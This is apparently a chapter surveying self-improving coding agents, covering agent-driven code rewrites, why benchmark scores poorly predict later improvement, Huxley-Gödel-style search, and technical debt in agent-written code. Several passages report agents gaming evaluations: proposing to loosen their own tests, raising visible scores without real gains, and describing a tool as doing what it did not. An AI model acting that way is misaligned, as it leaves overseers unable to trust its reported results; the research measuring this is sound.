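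The best evidence against lasting lock-in is that AI agents can now replace large programs quickly. Software engineers used to regard full rewrites as a classic mistake. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls a 2000 essay in which the well-known software writer Joel Spolsky blamed a rewrite for the decline of the browser company Netscape. In 2026, several companies rewrote large programs, with agents doing most of the work.

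Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and crashes and memory leaks kept recurring as a result. Rust, another language, prevents many of these errors automatically. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated all 535,496 lines in 11 days for about $165,000 in model use. Sumner, who created Bun, estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year, and says the team would never have done it by hand. Sumner writes that until very recently, the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for such a project.

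Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude working out how patterns in Zig should map onto Rust, and Claude wrote the results up as a guide. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece, and at least two others checked it for faults, seeing only the new code and not the writer's reasoning. The agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, and then the failing tests, until the whole test suite passed on all six platforms.

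This was possible because the old program showed in full detail what the new one should do, and because Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked unchanged on the Rust version. On one Linux system, the suite made about 1.39 million checks. An agent inventing a new design has no such guide, since it must also decide what the program should do.

GitHub's rebuild is closer to self-modification. The company used Copilot to rewrite the Copilot runtime, the scaffold behind its coding agents, from TypeScript into more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, writes that a rewrite of this size "wasn't affordable before agents". According to Engineer's Codex, it cost about $120,000 in model use and took three weeks of Toub's time, and Toub thinks a whole team would once have needed a year or two. Jovanović (2026), in *GitHub Copilot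 Runtime Rust Migration*, points out that colleagues reviewed the code and built the parts that connect it to other languages, although GitHub promoted the rewrite as the work of one engineer and a team of agents.

The two projects overcame lock-in in different ways. Bun's agents translated everything at once, and none of the new code worked when they finished writing it. An acceptance test that judged each step would have stopped them there. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that GitHub replaced one component at a time over about 14.5 weeks, using a bridge that let old and new code work together. GitHub kept releasing new versions throughout. This approach suits a step-by-step test much better, but the bridge is extra work that brings a benefit only once the move is well under way. In both cases, people decided that the whole move was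 worth making.

These results weaken the lock-in argument considerably. Lock-in to design X depended on its parts being hard to convert, and agents have now converted far larger programs in days or months. In the $n/i$ model, if repairing one dependent change takes an amount of work $c$, undoing change $i$ takes $c \times n/i$. Agents have sharply reduced $c$, but they also make changes faster, which raises $n$. If $c$ falls tenfold while $n$ grows tenfold, undoing change 5 takes as much work as before.

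The examples also warrant some caution, because Anthropic owns Bun and sells Claude, GitHub sells Copilot, and companies rarely publicise rewrites that fail. But the new Bun works in practice. Claude Code has used it since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the switch.

### What cheap rewriting leaves out

Sumner kept Bun's architecture the same and made the Rust code look like the Zig code. The project therefore shows that agents can cheaply change a program's language, which is easier than changing its design. If Bun's problems had come from its architecture, a faithful translation would have preserved them.

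Bun's translation from Zig to Rust was faithful and had excellent tests, but Sumner still lists 19 known regressions, all since fixed. In one, a placeholder value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that real projects reached. In another, a line that looked the same in both languages ran in every Zig build but was missing from the Rust release build.

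A small experiment suggests that such omissions are harder to catch when parts of the new code do not correspond clearly to parts of the old. In assay's *Agent Refactor Reporting*, agents received a finished piece of restructured code with one check missing, along with a log of the work. When the code had only moved to new files, agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. On a 2,782-line rewrite, they restored it in 8 of 74. They restored it in all 11 sessions on a rewrite that kept each old check as one matching rule, but the study did not isolate this as the cause.

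The problem is greater when outsiders depend on the program. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes moving the interface that customers and the company's own apps use to reach Claude. Claude wrote a first version of the core in about a week. Checking it was harder, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic checked the new interface against the existing one, and teams of agents tracked down the differences. This requires the old system to still be running, which is a reason to keep it for a while after changing shared infrastructure.

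Lower programming costs do not bring back lost data either, and they do little to help undo changes to model weights. A company that has stored old weights can easily load them again, but it then loses all the later training. Removing the effect of one early training decision while keeping the rest is harder. Training repeatedly adjusts the same numbers, so there is no separate part to take out and no source code to translate. The company can repeat the training from that point, which may be very expensive, or train the model further to counteract the effect, though researchers have found safety losses that further training did not repair.

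## Why a high score today says little about later improvement

Someone has to notice that a change was bad before undoing it. Most self-improving systems rely on the acceptance test to detect bad changes, so it matters a lot how well a version's score on present tasks predicts the quality of the versions that could follow it.

### Two versions with the same results

The coding agent can copy its database's field names into all forty tools or keep them in one shared file. Either way, the tools return the same answers at practically the same speed, and the agent gets the same score. The difference appears only when a later change renames a field, which takes forty edits if the names were copied and one edit if they are in the shared file.

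This is an example of a general limit. Let $r(a, \tau)$ be everything the acceptance test records when version $a$ attempts task $\tau$, such as whether it succeeded and how long it took. The score is some function $f$ of these records:

$$S(a) = f\big(r(a, \tau_1), \ldots, r(a, \tau_n)\big).$$

Suppose two versions, $a$ and $b$, have matching records on all $n$ tasks. Then $S(a) = S(b)$ for every $f$, because $f$ receives the same inputs for both. Let $M$ be metaproductivity, which is how good a version's descendants turn out to be. If $M(a)$ and $M(b)$ differ, no choice of $f$ can recover the difference, whether $f$ is a plain average or a model trained on thousands of earlier runs.

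Adding more tasks helps only if the two versions behave differently on at least one of them. Otherwise the designers need evidence other than results on present tasks. For example, they can have someone read the code, or change each version again and observe the result.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a small case in which even a test on every possible input would fail to distinguish two neural networks. Each network draws a skull by taking the position of a pixel and returning its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every pixel. One network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by picking the ones they found interesting. The researchers trained the other from random weights to reproduce the same skull, and the two pictures were effectively identical.

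Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the Picbreeder network, single weights changed the height of the mouth or made the skull wink, and the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing a weight produced meaningless distortions. They compare the trained network's internal structure to spaghetti code, where copied logic does the same job slightly differently in different places, and argue that such a structure also makes later learning harder. However, changing single weights shows only designs close to the present one, and it is still a hypothesis that large models have the same fault.

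Neither example shows how common such pairs are. If tidy code usually scored higher, a score could be a good guide to later improvement despite the exceptions.

### When scores do carry information

Scores predict later improvement better when the tasks resemble self-modification, as coding tasks do for an agent that edits its own code. The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on this overlap. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives poetry as an example where the overlap is missing, since an agent that learns to write better poems does not necessarily get better at changing its own code.

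Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows how much the two abilities can differ. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another, the meta agent, that can rewrite both parts. They first let hyperagents improve themselves at two jobs, predicting which research papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training simulated robots. They then moved the hyperagents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems.

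At first, the transferred hyperagents and the original, unimproved agent all scored a median of 0.0 on the new task. Each meta agent then had 50 rounds to produce better graders, with its own code frozen. The original meta agent's best grader still scored a median of 0.0, while the transferred hyperagents reached 0.630. Transferring only the meta agent gave a gain of 0.620, so nearly all of the advantage came from the meta agent, which makes the changes.

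Agents with the same score therefore differed enormously in what they could build, but the tie is weaker evidence than it seems. The original agent scored zero because its answers were not in the required format, and a zero does not distinguish an agent that nearly works from one that is far from working. The researchers also deliberately chose which hyperagents to transfer based on how much their descendants had improved.

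The gap also mostly closed in longer runs of 200 rounds, where the agents could rewrite their meta agents too. The original agent reached 0.610 and the transferred ones 0.640, a difference that was not statistically significant. In this case, a poor starting point slowed the system but had little effect on its final score.

### What happens when the top scorer always wins

A change can score higher by leaving work for later, for instance by handling a benchmark's odd cases with special rules instead of fixing the general method. A test that ignores this later work can therefore favor changes that create more of it. If scores were unrelated to later work, the changes the test accepted would create as much of it, on average, as the ones it rejected.

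In a simple model, a change gains $g = s + c$ points on the test, where $s$ is real improvement and $c$ comes from shortcuts. A negative $c$ means the change gives up some score now to make later work easier. Each point gained through shortcuts leads to a loss of two points later. Across proposed changes, $s$ and $c$ are independent and have the same bell-shaped distribution centered on zero.

On average, half of any gain then comes from shortcuts, and each shortcut point leads to a loss of two points later. If a change gains 10 points, about 5 of them come from shortcuts, so it will later lose about 10, which cancels the gain. Trying more proposals and keeping the best one raises the winning score, but the later loss grows with it. If each shortcut point led to a loss of three points instead, the highest scorers would on average be the worst choices.

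The result is much better if shortcuts vary less than real improvements do. With half the spread, shortcuts supply only a fifth of the gain, so the same 10-point change would lose 4 points later, for a net gain of 6. Picking the top scorer can therefore be a good rule, depending on how much the available shortcuts can raise the score now and how much they lower it later.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) reports proposed changes of this kind. The model that diagnosed the coding agent's failures occasionally suggested relaxing the evaluation by allowing more time or more retries, and the researchers blocked these changes.

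A 2026 study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, measured how often agents raise their score on visible evaluations without improving on ones the researchers held back. Agents built on three frontier models repeatedly optimised either code for graphics processors or solutions to algorithm problems. The visible score alone rose in 73.8% of the graphics-processor optimisations and 46.8% of the algorithm ones. The share of such cases grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

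The hidden tasks in that study were still present tasks, so these figures do not measure future costs. A designer could catch such failures by holding back part of the benchmark, but this would not reveal the field names copied into forty tools, because the tools would pass the hidden tasks too.

### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, ICLR 2026) proposes judging a version by its descendants. It calls the gap between a version's benchmark score and its potential to produce good descendants the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

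Like the Darwin Gödel Machine, their system keeps a tree of versions and can start the next change from any of them. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the current tree and $\pi$ the search method, meaning the rules for choosing what to modify, what to test and which version to hand over at the end. $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out, and $U$ is the share of tasks a version solves. The global metaproductivity of version $a$ is

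$$\text{GMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = E_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_\pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}, a)}\Big[U\big(\arg\max_{a' \in \mathcal{T}_B} \text{Score}_\pi(a')\big)\Big].$$

GMP is the average quality of the version the search finally picks if it modifies $a$ next and then runs to its end. The average covers all the ways the search could go. The final pick may come from anywhere in the tree, including branches unrelated to $a$.

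Clade metaproductivity is narrower. A clade, in biology, is an ancestor together with all its descendants, and the system takes its name from the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote about clades. If $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ is the clade of $a$ in the final tree,

$$\text{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = E_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_\pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}, a)}\Big[U\big(\arg\max_{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)} \text{Score}_\pi(a')\big)\Big].$$

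The only difference is that the final pick must now be $a$ or one of its descendants.

Both quantities depend on the version, the search method and the remaining budget. If only one change is left, a strong version whose design is hard to improve may have a higher CMP than a weaker but more adaptable one. The order may reverse if a hundred changes are left.

Wang and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 1, that anyone who knew the true CMP could reproduce the decisions of a Gödel machine. The proof needs several assumptions:

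- Only the performance of the final version counts, and the machine earns nothing along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so a version's expected result on a task does not depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
- The machine has full knowledge of the utility function, and its proofs use up none of the budget.
- The budget is finite and known, and each self-modification costs exactly one unit.

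In this setting, the machine has access only to a parent, its newest child and the remaining budget. If it accepts the child, the child becomes the next parent and the machine can never return to the old one. If it rejects the child, it modifies the same parent again. Every version it can still reach therefore descends from the one it has just chosen, so the expected final result of choosing a version equals that version's CMP. The best decision is to choose the version with the higher CMP and keep the parent in a tie, as a Gödel machine would.

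The theorem's guarantee does not cover decisions based on an estimate of CMP. Its assumptions also exclude losses included in the original Gödel machine, such as reward lost during the search for a proof, and irreversible effects on the outside world. Even a perfect CMP would measure later performance only on the same fixed set of tasks.

### Pooling the results of a whole family

Nobody knows the true CMP while the search is running, so the system estimates it from test results. Let $n^C_{\text{success}}(a)$ and $n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)$ be the total successes and failures so far of $a$ and all its descendants. The estimate is the pooled success rate:

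$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a) + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}.$$

Take two versions, each with two children, and let every version attempt 60 tasks.

| Version | Tasks it passed | Tasks its children passed | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 30 and 31 | 91 of 180, or 0.506 |
| B | 26 | 33 and 36 | 95 of 180, or 0.528 |

A's own score is four tasks higher than B's, but the pooled estimate ranks B higher because B's children improved on their parent much more than A's did.

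The system does not simply modify the version with the highest estimate, since a version with few results may be better than it looks. It uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying promising options against learning about uncertain ones. For each version, it draws a random success rate from the distribution

$$\text{Beta}\big(\tau(1 + n^C_{\text{success}}(a)),\ \tau(1 + n^C_{\text{failure}}(a))\big)$$

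and then modifies the version with the highest draw. The distribution is centred close to the pooled success rate and narrows as results accumulate. The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by what remains, so the draws become less random towards the end.

With $\tau = 1$, B gets a higher draw than A about two times in three. If the draws used only each version's own results, A would get the higher draw about three times in four. When nine tenths of the budget has been used, $\tau$ is 10 and B gets the higher draw about nine times in ten.

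The two approaches would disagree less often than this comparison suggests. B's better child is also in the tree, and at 36 of 60 it has both the highest score and the highest estimate, so a rule that always modifies the top scorer would pick it too.

Wang and colleagues also separated testing from modification. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine test each new version on a whole set of tasks as soon as it is created. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, choosing the version to test by a separate round of Thompson sampling based on each version's own results. Strong versions therefore get more tests, which pulls the pooled average towards the best descendants. This helps because CMP concerns the version picked at the end, not the family average. If B's better child had attempted 180 tasks at the same success rate, B's pooled result would have been 167 of 300, or 0.557.

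The system adds a new version when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of versions. After 800 tests, this allows about 55 versions with an average of about 15 tests each, so real estimates are rougher than the ones in the example.

### How well scores predicted later improvement

To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues ran SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and their own system. For each version in the finished trees, they found the best success rate among its descendants, excluding the version itself. They then calculated how closely the measure each method used to choose parents had tracked this rate.

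SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine use a version's own score as the guide, while the new system uses the pooled estimate. To keep the answer out of the prediction, Wang and colleagues removed the version itself from the pool, along with the whole branch that contained its best descendant. The weighted correlations give more weight to predictions based on more tests.

| Method | SWE-Verified-60, weighted | SWE-Verified-60, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
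|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

All the correlations are positive, so a high score is some indication of a good parent, but a weak one. Squaring the weighted correlations shows that a version's own score accounts for between 8% and 20% of the variation, while the pooled estimate accounts for about 61% and 39%.

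SICA, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the Huxley-Gödel Machine all started from the same agent, which scored 40% on SWE-Verified-60, a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. Their final agents scored 50.0%, 53.3% and 56.7% respectively. On Polyglot, scores rose from 20.3% to 25.4%, 27.1% and 30.5%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine also used fewer processor hours than the Darwin Gödel Machine, 517 compared with 1,231 on SWE-Verified-60. Wang and colleagues had expected this reduction because the Huxley-Gödel Machine runs tests and modifications in parallel.

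These final scores are weak evidence that the new system chooses better parents. On 60 tasks, the gap between 53.3% and 56.7% is only two successes, 32 against 34. Even if the two agents had matched on the other 58 tasks, that lead would be no more surprising than two coin tosses landing the same way. The comparison with SICA is also uneven, because SICA ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

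A larger run gives better evidence that the system improves agents. Using 8,000 tests on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the system raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%, a gain of 41 tasks. The final agent also scored higher than the starting agent on unseen tasks from another benchmark, 40.1% to 34.8%. But this run did not include the other two methods.

### How far to trust the correlations

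The correlations are more direct evidence of the mismatch, but they overstate the contrast. SICA and the Darwin Gödel Machine both use a version's own score as their guide, so they would have had the same correlation on the same tree. Their figures differ because each method grew its own tree. The 0.778 likewise comes from different versions than the 0.444 and the 0.285, so the trees may explain part of the difference.

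Chance variation in a version's own score also weakens the score's measured correlation with anything else. If chance caused as much variation in scores as real differences between versions did, a true correlation of 0.63 would be measured as about 0.44. The pooled estimate draws on more results, so it may predict better partly because the sample is larger. If so, testing each version on more tasks would remove some of the mismatch, even without data on descendants.

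Using the best descendant as the target creates another problem, because the highest score tends to rise with the number of descendants. Suppose every descendant has a 50% chance of solving each task, and scores differ only by chance. With 60 tests each, the best of two descendants will score about 54% on average and the best of twenty about 62%. Every method creates more descendants from the versions it favours, which raises their highest score and makes the measure that guides the method look more accurate than it is. Several versions may also share one outstanding descendant as their target, so the trees contain fewer independent cases than versions.

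The pooled estimate also depends on descendants, so for a version that has none yet, it equals the version's own score. When the coding agent first proposes moving its notes into a database, the method therefore adds nothing to an ordinary test. It can provide more information about the proposal only if the search later builds new versions from it.

Finally, the search can return to any ancestor, so a version with poor prospects wastes only some modifications and tests. The results therefore show that scores are a weak guide to which versions are worth building on, but not that any change was irreversible. The machine in Theorem 1 can never return to an abandoned parent, so it faces a much more serious problem than the system that Wang and colleagues tested.

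### An early gain that closed off a later one

An experiment on bacteria comes closer to showing a lost option, and it gave each starting point the same number of fresh attempts. For *Second-order selection for evolvability in a large Escherichia coli population* (2011), Woods, Barrick and colleagues revived bacteria frozen at generation 500 of a long laboratory experiment. They chose two clones from the line that later took over the population and two from lines that later died out.

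At generation 500, the eventual winners were 6.3% less fit than the eventual losers. If that gap had stayed constant, the winners would have gone extinct within about 350 generations. The researchers then replayed evolution from each of the four clones ten times, for 883 generations each time. At the end, the winners' descendants were on average about 2.1% fitter than the losers'.

Woods and colleagues traced part of the reversal to the gene *spoT*. A mutation in this gene gave a large benefit to an eventual winner but no significant benefit to an eventual loser. The losers carried an earlier mutation that was helpful in itself but removed most or all of the benefit of the *spoT* mutation. New *spoT* mutations appeared in clones from 6 of the 20 replays that started from winners and in none of the 20 that started from losers.

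A fitness test at generation 500 would have ranked the eventual losers above the eventual winners. The researchers knew which line had won when they picked the clones, so the experiment shows that such reversals happen but not how often. Bacteria also cannot rewrite an earlier mutation on purpose, whereas a coding agent that finds a conflict between two of its changes may be able to repair it.

### Successors to the Huxley-Gödel Machine

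Two systems built on this work in different ways in 2026. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, kept the pooled estimates and Thompson sampling but changed what an agent sees when it modifies itself. In the Huxley-Gödel Machine, the agent works from the record of a single failed task. The Mendel Gödel Machine can also show the agent two of its own attempts at different tasks, so that the agent can look for a recurring weakness. It can also show the agent another branch's attempt at a task the agent failed.

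The last option could make choosing the wrong branch less harmful. The agent doesn't copy the other branch's code, but it can work out what that version did well and build something similar. An improvement found on one branch is then less likely to be lost when the search continues from another.

Liu and colleagues compared the two systems using the same model and 200 tests each. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine raised it to 78.3%, a lead of three tasks. The gap was much larger on Polyglot, where the Mendel Gödel Machine raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine raised it to 77.9%. When the Mendel Gödel Machine couldn't use attempts from other branches, it scored 74.6% on Polyglot, slightly below the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which suggests that results vary by at least a few points from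 run to run.

Liu and colleagues also tested the agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark than Polyglot. The Huxley-Gödel agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot but scored 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro, below the 16.7% scored by the agent it started from. The Mendel agent scored 26.7%. A large gain on one set of coding tasks may therefore carry over to another set or disappear. Both systems choose parents in the same way, so these results are evidence about better edits, not about the pooled estimate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee maintainable changes.

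Fu and colleagues replaced the pooled estimate. They objected that the Huxley-Gödel Machine tests versions on randomly chosen tasks, so a version can look strong because it got easy ones. Their system, SIFT, gives every version that passes a quick check the same 50 tasks. Before a version attempts them, a language model compares its code with that of up to ten strong existing versions, so the search can build on a promising version without waiting for its test results. The model isn't shown the benchmark tasks or results.

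SIFT turns these comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method that assigns each version a strength $\theta$ and assumes that the judge prefers version $i$ to version $j$ with probability

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{\theta_i}{\theta_i + \theta_j}.$$

The system then favours parents that rank highly on both the judge's comparisons and test accuracy, and that it has not already modified many times. One comparison costs about 4 cents, while testing a version on 50 Polyglot tasks costs about $6.

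Because the judge reads code, it can distinguish between versions with identical results. In a run on TerminalBench, a set of long command-line tasks, the version it ranked highest did better on the full benchmark than the version with the top search score. The top scorer had solved 19 of 50 tasks in the search but averaged only 28.1% in three runs on the full benchmark, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge's choice had solved 18 of 50 and averaged 36.7%.

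The judge had found two flaws in the top scorer's code. Its main new feature, a checker for its own answers, was switched off by default. Its rewritten command tool started a fresh session on every call, although it was described as keeping the old one. Any later change that relied on that description would have inherited the second flaw.

The evidence that the judge can recognise a good parent is much weaker. On Polyglot, its ranking of 50 versions correlated with their test accuracy at 0.68 when it read complete files and at 0.40 when it read only the changes. Both figures concern a version's own accuracy, not that of its descendants. For descendants, Fu and colleagues describe a single case, in which the judge gave its highest rating to a version with middling accuracy and one of that version's children reached 42%, the best result in the run.

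## Technical debt in code that agents write and inherit

The flaws that Fu and colleagues' judge found in a top-scoring agent would have passed to every later version built on it. Inherited code can make later changes harder even when it works correctly, as with the database field names copied into forty tools. It can also be wrong, as when a tool drops the last line of every note and no test detects the error.

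The copied field names are technical debt, but the dropped line is an undetected error, which may take one line to fix. A more thorough acceptance test of present behaviour can catch the error but not the debt.

Several 2026 studies measured what happens when coding agents keep building on their own code. Some found steady decline and others found almost no debt, but much of this disagreement disappears when errors and debt are counted separately.

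### Code grows more tangled as agents extend it

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 programming problems whose requirements grow over three to eight checkpoints, with 196 checkpoints in total. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but it doesn't remember writing that code. The specification covers only what the program must do, so the agent decides how to organise the code.

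In one problem, an agent has to write a program that searches source code. At first the program only has to find text in Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, searches by code structure, automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent that writes its Python handling into the main search function will have much more to rewrite when a second language is added than one that gives each language its own module.

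The study tracked two measures of code quality. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complex. It uses cyclomatic complexity, $CC(f)$, which counts the independent paths through a function $f$. Code that runs straight through has a complexity of 1, and each branch or loop adds about 1. With $SLOC(f)$ as the number of lines of code in the function,

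$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{SLOC(f)}, \qquad \text{Erosion} = \frac{\sum_{f:\,CC(f) > 10} \text{mass}(f)}{\sum_{f} \text{mass}(f)}.$$

Suppose a program has one function with complexity 20 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 20 each, or 200 in total, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. If the agent adds its next feature to the large function, bringing it to complexity 30 and 144 lines, that function's mass rises to 360 and erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64. Putting the same feature into small new functions would lower erosion.

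Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

$$\text{Verbosity} = \frac{|\text{flagged lines} \cup \text{duplicated lines}|}{\text{all lines of code}}.$$

A line is flagged if it matches one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, and it counts once even if it is also a duplicate.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 started with a 38-line main function that used a standard library to read command-line options. By the eighth checkpoint, the function had 240 lines. The agent had replaced the library with its own loop, which repeated the same pair of branches for each of seven options.

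The average cost of a checkpoint grew 2.2 times from the start of a problem to the end. No agent passed every test at every checkpoint of any problem. GPT 5.5 passed all tests, including those from earlier checkpoints, at 14.8% of checkpoints, the highest rate of any agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the core tests, which cover what the specification explicitly mentions or shows, with 67.3%.

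These scores are out of date because newer models now exist, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It is hard to guess how much tidier their code is, because average erosion fell from 0.73 with GPT 5.2 Codex to 0.49 with GPT 5.5 but rose from 0.70 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.76 with Claude Opus 4.7.

Human code also decays, though less. In 473 open-source Python repositories, Orlanski and colleagues found an average erosion of 0.34, compared with 0.68 for agents, and an average verbosity of 0.19, compared with 0.44. Among repositories with enough history to judge, erosion had risen in 53% and verbosity in 68%. Erosion grew about five times as fast between checkpoints in agent code as between sampled commits in human code. This ratio is rough because a checkpoint adds a whole feature to a small new program, while a commit to an established project can be any size.

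Asking for better code helped at the start. A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT 5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But in most cases the code still got worse at about the same rate as before. The cost per checkpoint rose by 12.1% on average with this prompt and another that asked for a plan first.

### What tangled code costs an agent

When those prompts cut GPT 5.5's erosion by more than half, the share of checkpoints it passed in full fell from 14.8% to 9.2%, and its costs rose. If erosion made later checkpoints hard, they should have become easier. This is weak evidence about whether tangled code matters, because the prompts may have taken effort away from correctness, but the tidier code brought no net benefit within eight checkpoints.

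The cost may instead have grown because the programs got longer. Orlanski and colleagues checked how well several measures predicted what happened at the next checkpoint.

| Measure of the current code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | -0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated code | -0.042 | 0.114 |
| Lines of code | -0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion had practically no relation to whether the agent passed the next checkpoint and accounted for less than 3% of the variation in its cost. Program length accounted for about 25%. Some of that length is technical debt, because duplicated code makes a program longer, but most programs also grow when they do more.

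In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) tested the effect of untidy code on coding agents with six pairs of repositories. Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding such code. The repositories in each pair behaved identically and had the same architecture, but one broke more of SonarSource's coding rules. In one pair, the clean version had 94 violations and the messy one 2,825. Agents made one version of each pair from the other, by either degrading clean code or cleaning up messy code, and checked the result against the tests.

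Claude Sonnet 4.6 then attempted 33 tasks ten times on each version, for a total of 660 trials. Most of the tasks involved the parts of the code where the two versions differed most. The agent's pass rate was the same on both. On clean code it used 7 to 8% fewer tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run, and it returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

This is real technical debt, since the messy code had no extra errors, but it is small. A company that runs agents at large scale might care about 8% of its bill, though it would hardly consider that lock-in.

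However, the experiment leaves out the choices most likely to cause lock-in. Both versions of each repository had the same architecture, so the results cover long functions and repeated lines, but not decisions like the choice of the agent's database, which forty tools depend on.

### What a low completion rate proves

Benchmarks with long sequences of work do include such decisions. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) sets 69 tasks of 5 to 15 steps, and each step starts from the code the agent left after the previous one. A step can take hours. In one task, the agent writes an interpreter for version 5.1 of the programming language Lua and then updates it version by version to 5.5. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, passed 56.8% of steps but only 18.5% of whole tasks.

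It is tempting to read the gap between 56.8% and 18.5% as the price of building on one's own code. But a gap would appear even if the steps had nothing to do with each other, because an agent has to pass all of them to complete the task. If each step succeeds independently with probability $p$, a task of $k$ steps succeeds with probability $p^k$. For a task of the median length,

$$0.568^{8} \approx 0.011.$$

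Averaged over the actual lengths $k_1, \ldots, k_{69}$ of the tasks, the prediction is

$$\frac{1}{69}\sum_{j=1}^{69} 0.568^{k_j} \approx 0.021.$$

If the steps had been independent, the model would therefore have completed about 2% of the tasks. It completed nearly nine times as many. Its successes and failures were bunched together. Across the models, a step passed 70.2% of the time if the previous step had passed and 14.1% if it had failed.

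Technical debt, inherited errors or differences in task difficulty could each cause this bunching. A model that passed every step of 18% of the tasks and 47% of the steps in the others would produce almost exactly the same two figures, even if its earlier code never made later steps harder. Combining strong and weak models also increases the bunching. Most of the benchmark's checks retest earlier behaviour, so one error that the agent never repairs can cause several steps to fail.

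Version upgrades were the hardest type of task. Together, the nine models completed 2.9% of them, compared with 15.0% of tasks to speed up existing code. This is consistent with technical debt, because an upgrade changes the behaviour of a system that the agent designed for an older version. But most upgrade tasks also begin with a very large first step. For the PHP interpreter, the reference solution to that step is about 37,000 lines long.

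Some agents also recovered from failed steps. In one task, agents update a program for 14 successive versions of the Ethereum blockchain's rules. Three of the 36 runs passed the thirteenth step and six passed the fourteenth, so at least three passed the last step after failing the one before it.

Separating these explanations requires running the same step from correct code as well, which Zeng and colleagues list as future work. A comparison in *SWE-Milestone* (2026) suggests that the starting code can make a large difference. On one web project, Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model, did better when it attempted each stage independently than GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did when they built on their own earlier stages. The comparison does not show whether the stronger models did worse because of badly organised code or old bugs.

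### The same task from two histories

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent attempted the second and third changes in each sequence twice, once starting from the developers' code for the earlier changes and once from its own. The instructions, model and hidden tests were the same both times.

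Let $Y^D$ be 1 if the agent succeeds from the developers' code and 0 if it fails, and let $Y^A$ be the same for the agent's own code. The quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = E[Y^A - Y^D],$$

which is negative if agents do worse on their own code.

Five coding systems, each run with two different models, produced 1,996 pairs of attempts. Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). Both attempts at the first change in each sequence started from identical code, so that change serves as a check on chance. The difference there was 1.8 points in the opposite direction.

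The loss was 14.0 points under a stricter definition of success, which also required an attempt to pass all the tests from earlier changes. Pan and colleagues then divided the pairs by whether the agent's own code had passed those earlier tests at the start. The table uses the stricter definition.

| State of the agent's own code at the start | Pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code | Difference (95% interval) |
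|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | -14.0 (-16.1 to -11.9) |
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | -21.9 (-24.5 to -19.3) |
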